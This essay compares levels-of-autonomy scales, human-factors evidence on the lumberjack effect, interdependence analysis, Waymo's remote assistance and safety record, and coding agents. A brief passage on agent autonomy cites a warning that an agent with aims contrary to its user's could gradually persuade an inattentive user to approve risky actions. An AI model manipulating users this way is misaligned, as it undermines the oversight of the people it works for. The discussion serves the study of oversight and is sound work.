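Sheridan and Verplank's levels depend on when the person learns of each command. The watched copy is at level 6 if the software displays a command long enough for the programmer to stop it. If the command has already run by the time it appears, the watched copy is at level 7, the same as the overnight copy, because the scale does not distinguish between reading the report a second later and reading it the next morning.

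Feng and colleagues' scale puts the three copies at different levels, though none fits perfectly. The supervised copy needs approval before every action, like an L1 agent, but it makes its own plans, which an L1 agent leaves to the user. The watched copy is at L3 because the programmer can pause it and request changes. It would be at L2 if the programmer could also take over its work, and at L5 if there were only an off switch. The overnight copy is at L4 if its developers built it to stop for the programmer when it gets stuck, and at L5 if they gave it no way to stop for the programmer. In auto mode, a second model checks the overnight copy's commands, but this does not lower the level because the second model did not make the original request and so is not a user.

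If we read the A scale as a description of oversight, the supervised and watched copies are both at A.2, where the person in charge must stay engaged and be ready to take control. All three copies get the same grade if we read it as a description of ability, although a strict judge might choose A.3 rather than A.4 for a coding agent.

No scale reverses the order of the copies. The scales differ only in which differences between copies change the grade, so converting a grade from one scale to another is risky. For example, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) equates A.3 with L2, but in the table the copy at L3 is only at A.2.

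### When users change the setting

The people who use or configure an agent often make the final decision about how much autonomy it has. Staufer and colleagues used public information to classify 30 widely used products by the five user roles, and found that most covered a range of levels. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ranged from L2 to L4. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build their own agents by filling in templates. It operates at L1 to L3 while the customer designs an agent, but the finished agent can operate at L5, starting work whenever a database changes. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but customers can turn this requirement off.

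A definition based on how much user involvement an agent's design requires can't give HubSpot's product a single level, because HubSpot designed the options and the customer chose among them. Feng and colleagues could reply that the customer is also a designer. Or they could say that developers choose a range and a default, an employer may impose a maximum, as ExxonMobil does, and the user picks a level within those limits. Their proposed autonomy certificates would likewise state a maximum level.

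Either reply works, but both bring the position closer to the relational view. If an agent's level depends on who configured it last, stating the level requires naming a particular deployment and the people in it. Even then, the setting may not match what happens. Feng and colleagues recognise that an L4 user may lose interest and approve everything, which would make the user little more than an observer even though the software was still set to L4.

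### When the model decides whether to ask

At L2, L3 and L4, the agent has to judge when to involve its user. Suppose a programmer tells two models to ask before doing anything consequential. One asks for approval before renaming a database column, while the other treats the change as routine and makes it without asking. The setting and task are the same, but the second model acts with less human direction because it interprets "consequential" more narrowly.

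Some scales include this judgement in the definition of a level. On the six-level scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), an agent at level 3 can decide when to hand control back to a person. Morris and colleagues say developers should test whether a system asks for help when it should, and think their collaborator, expert and agent levels may work well only in systems that do. A model that overestimates its skill will ask too rarely, whatever its developers intended. Feng and colleagues also warn that an agent with aims contrary to its user's might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

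Developers can try to control how readily a model asks for input, through training or written instructions, so this tendency is also a setting in a sense, though a much less exact one than a switch. Ordinary software prevents the supervised copy from running a command without approval, however confident the model is. At L5, the model's judgement about when to ask makes no difference because there is nobody to ask. Between these extremes, an agent's autonomy depends on both the rule its developers chose and how the model applies it. Replacing the model in an L4 agent may therefore change how autonomous the agent is, even if every setting stays the same.

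## Whether levels of automation predict how people and machines perform together

A company that gives an agent more freedom needs to know how this will affect the work, including when the agent fails. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, commonly say that the more of a job a machine takes over, the better the job goes while the machine works and the worse it goes when the machine fails. If that holds everywhere from operating theatres to power stations, designers can learn something important from a system's level of automation, whether autonomy is a property of the system or of the arrangement around it. If it holds only in some arrangements, they have to study each one.

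### The lumberjack effect

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the prediction with software that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. A surgeon with a highly automated version should work faster, more accurately and with less effort than one with a less automated version. But if the software makes a mistake, the surgeon with the highly automated version should do worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

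The usual explanation is that people lose situation awareness, their knowledge of what a system is doing and what it is likely to do next. When a machine does more, its operator can attend to other things, but then has to catch up when the machine fails.

Endsley and Kaber tested an early form of this idea in 1999. Thirty people worked on a simulated control task at different levels of automation, which assigned four functions to the person, the computer or both: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. The automation failed several times during the trials. While it worked, it helped people most when the computer carried out the actions, but people who had left that function to the computer recovered less well after a failure.

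These results fit the prediction, but others do not. When the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and *better* awareness, while performance improved only slightly. Performance was significantly worse when the person and computer generated options together than when either generated them alone.

### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over a later stage of the task, had a higher level of automation within a stage, or both. Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the team ranked each experiment's conditions from least to most automated, then ranked them again by their results. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree completely,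 −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people do significantly better with the highest than with the other two, which do not differ. Of the three pairs of conditions, two agree with the ranking by automation and one is a tie. Allowing for the tie, tau is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82. Tau would be the same whether the highest degree saved people a second or an hour, because it measures how consistently performance improves as automation increases, not the size of the improvement.

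| Measure | Experiments | Average tau as automation increases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. The evidence is strongest for the benefit to routine performance. The effect on awareness only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the effect on workload just missed it.

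Results varied widely between experiments. In a 2000 study by Kaber, Onal and Endsley, people remotely controlled a simulated robot, and the results fit all four predictions, with a tau of −0.41 for recovery and −0.63 for awareness. Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment has a tau of almost zero for recovery and +0.60 for awareness. Its tau for workload is +0.80, meaning that people felt busier as automation increased, although Endsley and Kaber had reported a lower workload when the computer made the decisions. Ranking so many conditions on a single scale may hide the effect of automating one particular function.

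Six of the experiments Onnasch and colleagues reviewed compared systems on either side of the step from analysing information to choosing an action. Among these, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, a much steeper trade-off than in the full set. The researchers suggested that people who choose actions themselves stay better prepared to take over. The team found no medium level that gave the benefits without the drawbacks, and advised designers who worry about recovery to keep people involved in decisions.

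However, only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and members of the same team had helped to run both. The finding may well be right, but two experiments are weak support for a rule about how to divide work between people and machines.

The method also works only if researchers can tell which of two systems is more automated. None of the 18 experiments compared a system that was highly automated at an early stage with one that was moderately automated at a later stage, and the team said it could not have ranked such a pair. The two undersea vehicles, one of which finds the lost instrument while the other picks it up, are such a pair, so the lumberjack effect cannot be used to make predictions about them.

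### Students and professionals

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. They looked at those four separately and added one of their own from a nuclear power plant simulator. They added another in a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. The table shows what happened in all six as automation increased.

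| Participants and setting | Routine performance | Recovery from failure | Awareness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military staff outside their speciality, drone simulator | Worse | Not reported | No difference |
| Serving military staff, laboratory simulator with futuristic tasks | No difference | Not reported | No difference |
| Air traffic controllers, medium-fidelity simulator | No difference | No difference | No difference |
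| Airline pilots, full simulator | Better | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mostly engineers, nuclear simulator | Better | No difference | No difference |
| Licensed nuclear operators, full simulator | No difference | Not reported | Better |

No row of the table shows the full trade-off. But "no difference" means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and small experiments often miss real ones. The drone experiment had six participants, and the one with futuristic tasks had three in each condition. The table gives good reason to doubt that the lumberjack effect is universal, but it is weak evidence that the effect disappears among professionals.

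The engineers in the fifth row worked at a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF. Automated procedures made their routine work more efficient without affecting recovery, awareness or workload. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that the engineers worked alone instead of in crews and did not have to use the automated procedures. An engineer who ignored the procedures would be unlikely to show any loss of awareness that relying on them might cause.

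### The stuck valve

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports in full the experiment with licensed operators, which is the most direct challenge to the lumberjack effect. Eight crews worked in a full simulator of a nuclear control room, with software that helped them through the procedure for testing the plant's pressure relief system. Each crew worked without automation and with three increasing degrees of it. During the test, a relief valve stuck open. The crew had to notice this and shut another valve to compensate, then deal with the stuck valve again when a later disturbance made the relief system operate.

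Crews with more automation were no slower to respond and performed no worse, and their workload did not change. Their awareness improved, and the effect was large. But the operators said that as automation increased, they worked less well with it and had more difficulty carrying out the procedures.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, chiefly because the software kept working when the valve failed. Working software might well help a crew cope with a broken valve. To test the lumberjack effect, the researchers would have had to make the software disappear halfway through a procedure or recommend a wrong step.

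They also criticised the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, and the experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure. Wickens and colleagues also thought the operators' complaints deserved more weight, because the lumberjack effect would lead one to expect them.

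In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each of these criticisms and stood by their conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time or task performance, which partly answers the complaint about numbers.

The complaint about the valve depends on what counts as an automation failure. Jamieson and Skraaning returned to that question in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which uses three aviation incidents to challenge a narrow definition. An autopilot that receives a false altitude reading may work exactly as designed and still endanger the aircraft, and from the pilots' point of view it has failed. Whether the stuck valve was an automation failure therefore depends on where the automation ends and the plant begins, much as the comparison of the two coding agents depended on whether the permission setting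 was part of the agent. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves classified the result as routine performance in 2018, but by 2020 they were presenting it as performance after a failure.

The two sides are partly describing different events. The experiment is decent evidence that automated procedures need not make skilled crews worse at handling a broken plant. It provides little evidence of what those crews would do if the procedures themselves were wrong. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the lumberjack effect's relevance to complex work remained an open question, and noted that reports on aviation accidents often mention the same problems among experienced pilots. Those reports are biased, though, because accident investigators don't examine flights on which the crew took over smoothly.

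### Where the freed attention goes

The results on awareness may conflict because automation frees attention but does not determine where it goes. A nuclear crew with less paperwork to follow can spend more time watching the reactor, so its awareness may rise. Someone with a second task or a telephone may stop watching altogether. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that drivers' awareness deteriorated when they did other things at the wheel. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, observe that findings on partly automated driving have remained mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on, and others did not.

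If this explanation is right, the same level of automation can raise awareness in one workplace and lower it in another, and predicting which requires knowing what else the people there have to do. That supports the relational view on a question that experiments can settle. Levels are still useful, because a higher level gives people more opportunity to stop paying attention.

The explanation also affects how far the results from nuclear crews apply to language-model agents. Licensed operators train for years, work in teams and have little to do on shift except run the plant. A programmer who supervises five coding agents while doing other work is probably more like the students, at least in having no training for when the software fails.

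### The 2018 debate

Jamieson and Skraaning wrote their paper for a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* on whether levels of automation were worth keeping. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue opened with a paper by David Kaber, the engineer who ran the 1999 experiment with Endsley. The opening paper proposed that researchers describe how people actually respond at each level and use those descriptions to build more detailed frameworks, as Kaber later summarised in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019). As an example, the opening paper worked out SAE's driving levels in finer detail.

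Kaber conceded that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results, but thought designers should keep the levels because they were convenient and nobody had a better replacement. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, similarly argued that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others would address some of Kaber's concerns.

Jamieson and Skraaning thought that finer levels would not help if the concept itself was faulty. They doubted that a model that predicts badly can be useful, particularly to people who design nuclear plants. They also thought that the lack of a replacement did not make the model's predictions any better.

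Jamieson and Skraaning found it surprisingly hard to apply levels of automation to real work. For a 1998 study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had designed six realistic scenarios and classified them by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check those classifications against records of what the plant's automatic devices had done. They counted the actions of the controllers, protections and automatic programs and subtracted the number of times a person had stepped in. They also tried adding up the time each device was active, combining the counts with the durations, and leaving out human interventions. No formula reproduced the experts' classifications, and by changing the formula they could give a scenario almost any level.

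This is a bigger problem for levels of automation than one experiment that found no trade-off. In a laboratory, the researcher sets the level by deciding what the software will do, so the level is known. In a working plant, dozens of devices act at once and people intervene in some of them. If competent analysts can't agree on the level there, they can't use it to predict performance.

Airlines had the same difficulty. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines that had given their pilots a simple ladder of automation levels. With experience, some of the airlines dropped it. Pilots select the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features separately, in combinations that do not form a ladder. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling,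 a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone there had found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

These cases show the limits of giving a whole job a single level of automation. They are less of a problem for the narrower claim that taking decisions away from people makes recovery harder, because a designer can usually say who makes a particular decision, even if nobody can agree on the overall level.

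### Interdependence analysis

In the same special issue, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who work on human-robot teams, proposed replacing levels with interdependence analysis. Analysts using this method examine what the people and machines doing a job need from one another, rather than how much of the job to automate. Bradshaw was also lead author on the essay about the myths of autonomous systems.

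An analyst divides the job into parts and lists the abilities that each part requires. For each ability, the analyst judges whether the machine can manage alone reliably, can manage alone but sometimes fails, can only contribute, or can do nothing. The analyst then judges whether a person's help is necessary, would make the work more reliable, would make it more efficient, or is impossible. The analyst repeats the exercise with the person doing the work and the machine helping. Wherever help is necessary or worthwhile, the design has to make it possible. Johnson and colleagues break this down into three requirements.

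- *Observability* means that each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's state, knowledge and plans.
- *Predictability* means that each partner's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on them when planning.
- *Directability* means that each partner can influence what the other does.

One of their examples is a walking robot that has to plan its footsteps. Suppose it must cross a pile of rubble while an operator watches from a distance. The details below are invented to illustrate how an analysis might go.

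| Part of the job | What the robot can do alone | What the operator can add | What the design needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examine the ground | Measures shapes well but cannot tell a loose block from a solid one | Recognises loose blocks in the camera picture | A display that puts the camera picture and the robot's map side by side |
| Choose where to step | Usually finds a good route | Spots the occasional bad foothold | Planned footsteps that appear before the robot moves and that the operator can shift one at a time |
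| Keep its balance | Does so reliably | Nothing, because a person reacts too slowly | A warning if a shifted footstep would make the robot fall |

Suppose the robot plans eight steps and the fifth lands on a loose block. The operator can see the mistake before the robot moves because the plan is observable, and can drag the fifth footstep onto solid ground because it is directable. The robot then recalculates the remaining three steps. Because the robot is predictable, the operator can trust it to walk where the display shows and need not watch each foot. If any of these properties is missing, the operator can't make good use of what they know. For example, an operator who can see the bad step but not move it has to reject the whole plan, and the next one may be just as bad.

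A second robot with the same planner might only announce that it has a route and wait for the operator to press a button. Both robots act only with approval, so both are at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But the second robot's operator has no way to catch the problem with the loose block. Interdependence analysis therefore predicts that the first robot will fall less often, while the level of automation gives no reason to expect a difference. Similarly, two coding agents might both ask permission for every command, but only one might show the programmer the plan that the command belongs to.

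### Whether the rival method predicts better

The best-known evidence for interdependence analysis comes from a series of difficult robot contests run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Johnson's colleagues at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used the method to design their entry. They won the simulated round in 2013 and came second in the final two years later, but they also had excellent engineers and software for walking. Nobody can tell how much of the success was due to the method, because there was no second team with the same robot and engineers but a design based on levels.

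Other researchers have reached similar design advice in different ways. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) uses aviation cases in which the cockpit did not convey to the crew what the automatic flight system was doing, a failure of observability. A NASA training presentation describes the lumberjack effect but adds that transparency can reduce it by supporting awareness. Onnasch and colleagues had looked for this benefit in their 18 experiments and did not find it, but they thought they had too little data to rule it out. Cooke goes further in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* and places each failure in a system of several people and several machines.

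All this makes interdependence analysis a sensible design method, but as a theory it has faced less demanding tests than the lumberjack effect. The lumberjack effect predicts which way four measurements will move in any workplace, so an experiment can contradict it, and some have. A table of interdependencies applies to one job and one team. It shows where trouble is likely but not how much, and if trouble appears somewhere else, the analyst can add a row. Two analysts may also fill in the table differently, the same weakness that Jamieson and Skraaning found in levels of automation.

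Researchers could compare the two methods fairly by building several versions of one system that differ both in level of automation and in how well people can observe and direct it. Before any trials, one group of analysts would predict the results from the levels alone and another from tables of interdependencies. The trials would have to include failures of the automation itself, to meet the objection about the valve, and trained users as well as students.

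Language-model agents would suit such an experiment, because developers can change their permissions and displays without changing the model. So far, research on AI assistance has produced more warnings than tests like this. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that systems meant to support a person's decision often end up making it, leaving the person as a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. Onnasch and colleagues found the steepest trade-off at this same step from analysis to choice. If an agent makes all the decisions overnight and the programmer returns to a broken program in the morning, the lumberjack effect predicts a slower repair. Interdependence analysis predicts that the delay will depend largely on whether the agent left a record of its decisions that the programmer can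 follow.

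## What driverless cars show about the two accounts

Driverless taxis test both accounts on a larger scale than any simulator. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs thousands of similar cars in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. If autonomy is a property of the machine, the cars should need less and less human help as their software improves. If it belongs to the arrangement, people should still do a good deal of work to keep the cars moving, though not from the driver's seat.

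### The ladder as a roadmap

Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe, two social researchers who interviewed developers of the technology, argue against the common reading of SAE's six levels of driving automation as a forecast, in which cars climb from one level to the next and people do less at each step until they have no role at Level 5. They say this reading rests on myths: that automation advances in a straight line, that it simply replaces human work, and that more of it is better. They would rather ask on which roads, with what infrastructure and among which other road users a system works.

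Trains illustrate their point. London's Victoria line has run automatically since 1968, and the Docklands Light Railway has had no drivers on board since it opened in 1987. The automation on these trains is much simpler than a driverless car's, and it works because the railway keeps almost everything else off the track. Engineers can therefore remove a driver by changing the surroundings instead of improving the machine, and the SAE levels don't account for that. Stayton (2015) had already concluded in a master's thesis that car automation was "far more hybrid than is often recognized".

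SAE International never endorsed the roadmap in its standard. It lists several purposes for the levels, such as clarifying the driver's role and helping lawmakers decide what their rules cover, but planning the industry's future is not among them. Since 2018, SAE has also warned in the standard that the level numbers do not imply an order of deployment, though its publicity has been less careful.

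SAE assigns levels by what a system's designers intend, so Stayton and Stilgoe go too far when they say that a prototype with a backup driver can be no higher than Level 3. Their underlying worry is still reasonable, because a company can advertise a Level 4 car while a person in the front seat prevents its accidents.

The roadmap has been a poor forecast. Waymo never sold the public a Level 3 car on the way to Level 4, and some engineers think Level 3 is the harder of the two, because a person has to take over at short notice. Waymo's progress since reaching Level 4 has all been within that level, so anyone who followed only the level would have missed it. In early 2021 Waymo ran cars without drivers in about 50 square miles around Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had 13 operating areas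 by November 2026.

### What the cars are attached to

*The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021) draws on about 50 interviews with developers, researchers and others, conducted between 2019 and 2021. It uses "attachments" for everything a supposedly independent car relies on. These include sensors, software and maps inside the car; lane markings, traffic lights and pedestrians' habits on the road; and investors, regulators and support staff further away. The maps are precise to the centimetre, and one mapping specialist described a team of 100 people in India who labelled laser scans for such maps. Learning also happens mostly outside the car. One interviewee explained that a car on the road only records data, and the company's central computers learn from it for the whole fleet.

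The interviewees dealt with attachments in three ways. Some hoped to overcome them with enough data, so that roads and pedestrians would not have to change. Others planned to "solve the world one place at a time" by mapping a city carefully and keeping the cars inside it. A third group wanted to simplify the surroundings, for example by improving the infrastructure within a limited area.

The first group had a good argument about cost. A veteran of DARPA's desert races for driverless vehicles told Tennant and Stilgoe that a company could spend all its billions on one car and then copy it for "essentially zero". Most developers accepted that people were doing a lot of hidden work for the cars, but expected the cost of that work to fall sharply once the cars were ready for use at scale.

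Tennant and Stilgoe were more doubtful. They advise looking for where else in the system people are working when they disappear from the driver's seat. They also quote Melissa Cefkin, an anthropologist who had moved from Nissan to Waymo: "Autonomy is not an attribute intrinsic to a single entity." Researchers can measure whether hidden work shrinks as a fleet grows, which is unusual in this dispute.

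### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about the staff who help their vehicles remotely. In Waymo's reply to Markey (2026), the company's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, said about 70 remote-assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. About half the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

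The agents advise the cars but do not drive them. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, its software sends a request, and an available agent might answer a question about the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. The exchange usually takes seconds, and the software can reject the advice. In the vast majority of cases, the software resolves the situation before the agent answers. No agent watches a particular car continuously. A senior team deals with collisions, the police and towing. It can also move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, though as of February Waymo had used this capability only in training.

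One agent for every 43 cars understates the staffing, because agents work in shifts. Keeping 70 agents on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 11,760 hours of work, or about 294 people working 40 hours each, which is one employee for every ten cars. Waymo (2026) reports that the fleet covers over four million miles and 400,000 rides a week, so each ride takes an average of a little under two minutes of agent time, including time spent waiting for requests. Human drivers averaging 20 miles per hour would need 200,000 hours to cover the same distance, which is 5,000 full-time jobs. At that speed, remote assistance takes about 6% of the hours that driving would.

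The trend is harder to establish. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company, had 1.5 operations workers for every car, and that they intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise told CNBC that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The two figures are compatible, because the first covers all the operations staff. Waymo in 2026 had two or three times as many cars per remote assistant as Cruise had in 2023, but Waymo's figure covers its entire fleet. If only half its cars were on the road at a time, and Cruise had counted only cars in service, Waymo would have had about one assistant for every 21 cars on the road, close to Cruise's ratio.

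Waymo's cars probably need less human help per mile than they used to. McNamara writes that better software has materially reduced requests per mile, though he gives no figures. TechCrunch reported a recall of nearly 4,000 Waymo cars in June 2026. If 70 agents were still on duty then, each would have had about 57 cars, but Waymo may well have hired more agents.

How often remote agents change what a car does would be more informative than how many agents there are. All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The same report describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The car's software could have rejected the advice but did not. One agent for every 43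 cars may be a small staff, but a single answer from an agent can still determine what a car does.

A defender of the machine's autonomy can reply that human drivers take advice too. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Gerardo Interiano of the driverless-truck company Aurora compares remote assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. We don't think a dispatcher is controlling a truck remotely when he tells its driver about a closed road. If a Waymo car loses its connection, it is designed to keep driving until it finds a safe place to pull over. So the car can keep its passengers safe without remote assistants but may be unable to finish the trip. How self-sufficient it is depends on whether its task is to drive safely or to run a taxi service.

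Tesla divides the driving between people and software differently in its two services. As of March 2026, drivers using the feature it calls Full Self-Driving had to supervise it constantly. Since June 2025, Tesla has also run a taxi service in Austin that it describes as fully autonomous. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, the service's remote staff may drive a car themselves as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and they cannot exceed 10. This lets Tesla rescue a stuck car without sending somebody to it, but a person is then driving the car. Waymo's agents have less direct control, so the numbers of remote staff at the two companies are not directly comparable.

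### The driver's other jobs

Remote agents are a small part of the staff behind Waymo's cars. McNamara's letter also lists mechanics, electricians who maintain chargers, depot builders, security guards, and professional drivers who check the technology. He says the company is creating thousands of jobs. If most of these jobs are permanent, they could offset a good part of the 5,000 drivers, although ordinary taxis need mechanics and cleaners too.

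Taxi drivers also do things besides driving. They discourage passengers from making a mess, as King (2026) points out in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, and without a driver the mess is left for depot staff. They also wake people up. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep on his way home from a party in Los Angeles and woke to find firefighters opening the door to ask if he was all right. A driver would have turned round and spoken to him. The city's emergency services now do some of that work, which no count of Waymo's employees will include.

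Waymo also chooses where its cars go, which is the second of the strategies that Tennant and Stilgoe described. With this strategy, it has expanded far beyond a suburb of Phoenix. Analysts have cautioned that the cars' safety data came only from urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). People make the maps and select the cities before any passenger gets in, so even a trip with no request for help depends on their work.

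### The crash record

None of this support explains how well the cars avoid crashes. By mid-November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week, Fortune reported that month. Waymo (2026) analysed over 270 million of its cars' driverless miles to the end of June and found 82% fewer crashes causing injury (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. There were 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

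Waymo's assessment of its own cars deserves some suspicion, but outsiders have found much the same. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an institute that American insurers fund, reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 81% fewer crashes with injuries. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind those results, found that the cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did.

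Remote agents contribute little to this record. They take seconds to answer, and a car that has to brake for a child has only a fraction of a second. McNamara says that requests for help are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time. The cars avoid collisions without human direction, and they do it better than most of the drivers they replace. The ability is in the software, so Waymo can install it in another car. Someone who thinks autonomy is a property of the system would expect this.

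The size of the advantage still depends on the surroundings. Axios reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and a slightly higher rate than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. Comparing similar cars in different cities is fairly close to the test of exact copies, but it is imperfect because each city's cars are measured against that city's drivers, and San Franciscans may drive more carefully. The record also comes mostly from three areas that don't get much snow. By Waymo's own breakdown, Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles accounted for 89% of the miles.

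Empty cars may account for some of the reduction in injuries. A car with a human driver always has someone in it who could be hurt, while Waymo's cars in California drive nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But empty cars can't explain why Waymo's cars have fewer crashes of every reportable kind.

### The freeway ban

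On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) attributes the order to two incidents. On November 5, three of the cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions, but the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety because they kept entering zones where people were working.

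KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) recounts that Waymo cars had driven into construction zones before, on May 18, and that restrictions and corrective measures followed. The June recall was supposed to prevent this from happening again. After the November order, Waymo halted freeway driving everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas. The cars kept driving on city streets, and the California ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem.

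The ban is consistent with the crash record. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page compared the cars with human drivers on surface streets, and doing well there is weak evidence of safety on freeways. The incidents also involved no crashes, so they would not change the crash rate, even though a road worker could have been killed.

Each account explains part of what happened. Three cars made the same mistake at one closure, and others had made it in May, which suggests a weakness in their shared software. Adding agents might not have helped, because agents respond to requests, and a car that does not recognise a closure may not send one. But the order changed what the cars could do on their own without altering the cars. On November 10 a Waymo in San Francisco could take the freeway to the airport without anyone's approval. Two days later an identical car could not, although the SAE level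 was 4 on both days.

### If the remote staff disappeared

If Waymo ran 100,000 cars in a few years with ten agents on duty, it would be false that driving work had merely moved from the front seat to a call centre. That claim is already mostly false of the hours spent driving, if remote assistance takes about 6% of them. "Moved and not removed" better describes the driver's other jobs, such as cleaning the car or looking after passengers.

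If driverless cars never needed an agent's help on any road, they would still depend on depots, maps, road crews and regulators. Human drivers also need garages and firefighters and have to obey road closures, so these dependencies would not show that a driverless car was less autonomous than a person. The moderate relational claim, that a degree of autonomy has to be stated for a particular task and particular people, would still hold but would have less to explain, because people could call these cars more autonomous than today's without naming the road. The strong claim, that there is no autonomy apart from relations, is compatible with any ratio of agents to cars, so a ratio of one agent to 43 cars is not evidence for it.

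The relational writers did predict several things correctly. Tennant and Stilgoe wrote in 2021 that the question about self-driving cars was where they would arrive, not when, and Waymo has since expanded city by city. They also warned that a boundary on a map cannot fully define the conditions a car will meet, because the same street may hold a traffic jam, a parade, a construction project or a crash at different times. One of their interviewees had described motorways as "reasonably scripted", but five years later roadworks and a police operation led to the cars being banned from motorways.

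Other expectations look too pessimistic. Tennant and Stilgoe thought the technology's limits became clearer as developers gathered more data, and they described Waymo's cars as still "corralled". They did not foresee 13 operating areas or a large safety advantage. They also gave no figure for how much human help would persist, so almost any amount could fit their expectations.

Counting requests for help per mile would be a sharper test. If the need for help depends mainly on the software, a car that rarely needs help in Phoenix should rarely need it in a new city. If it depends mainly on the arrangement, requests per mile should jump whenever Waymo enters a new city or starts using a new type of road, then fall as its staff map the place and learn its quirks. Waymo already records requests by city and time of day, but treats the numbers as a trade secret.

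## What determines how independently language-model agents work

Two AI companies have published figures on how often people step in while coding agents work, whereas Waymo keeps its data on its cars' requests for help secret. Researchers can also run one model in several set-ups and several models in one set-up, which would be hard to do with cars. These figures and experiments allow a fairly direct comparison of the view that autonomy is a property of the system with the view that it is a property of the arrangement around it.

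### What each account predicts

Suppose two software companies each try the same two models. The first company writes clear requests and has automatic tests for all its code, while the second writes vague requests and has few tests. Both give the agents the same permissions and count how many of 100 tasks each agent finishes without human direction after the initial request. Each row below uses invented numbers to show one way the trial might turn out.

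| Possible result | Model A, first company | Model B, first company | Model A, second company | Model B, second company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model matters most | 80 | 40 | 78 | 42 |
| The arrangement matters most | 80 | 78 | 40 | 42 |
| Each makes a separate contribution | 80 | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| The ranking flips | 80 | 50 | 40 | 70 |

If autonomy is intrinsic to the model, changing companies should make hardly any difference, as in the first row. If autonomy is purely relational, changing models should make hardly any difference, as in the second row.

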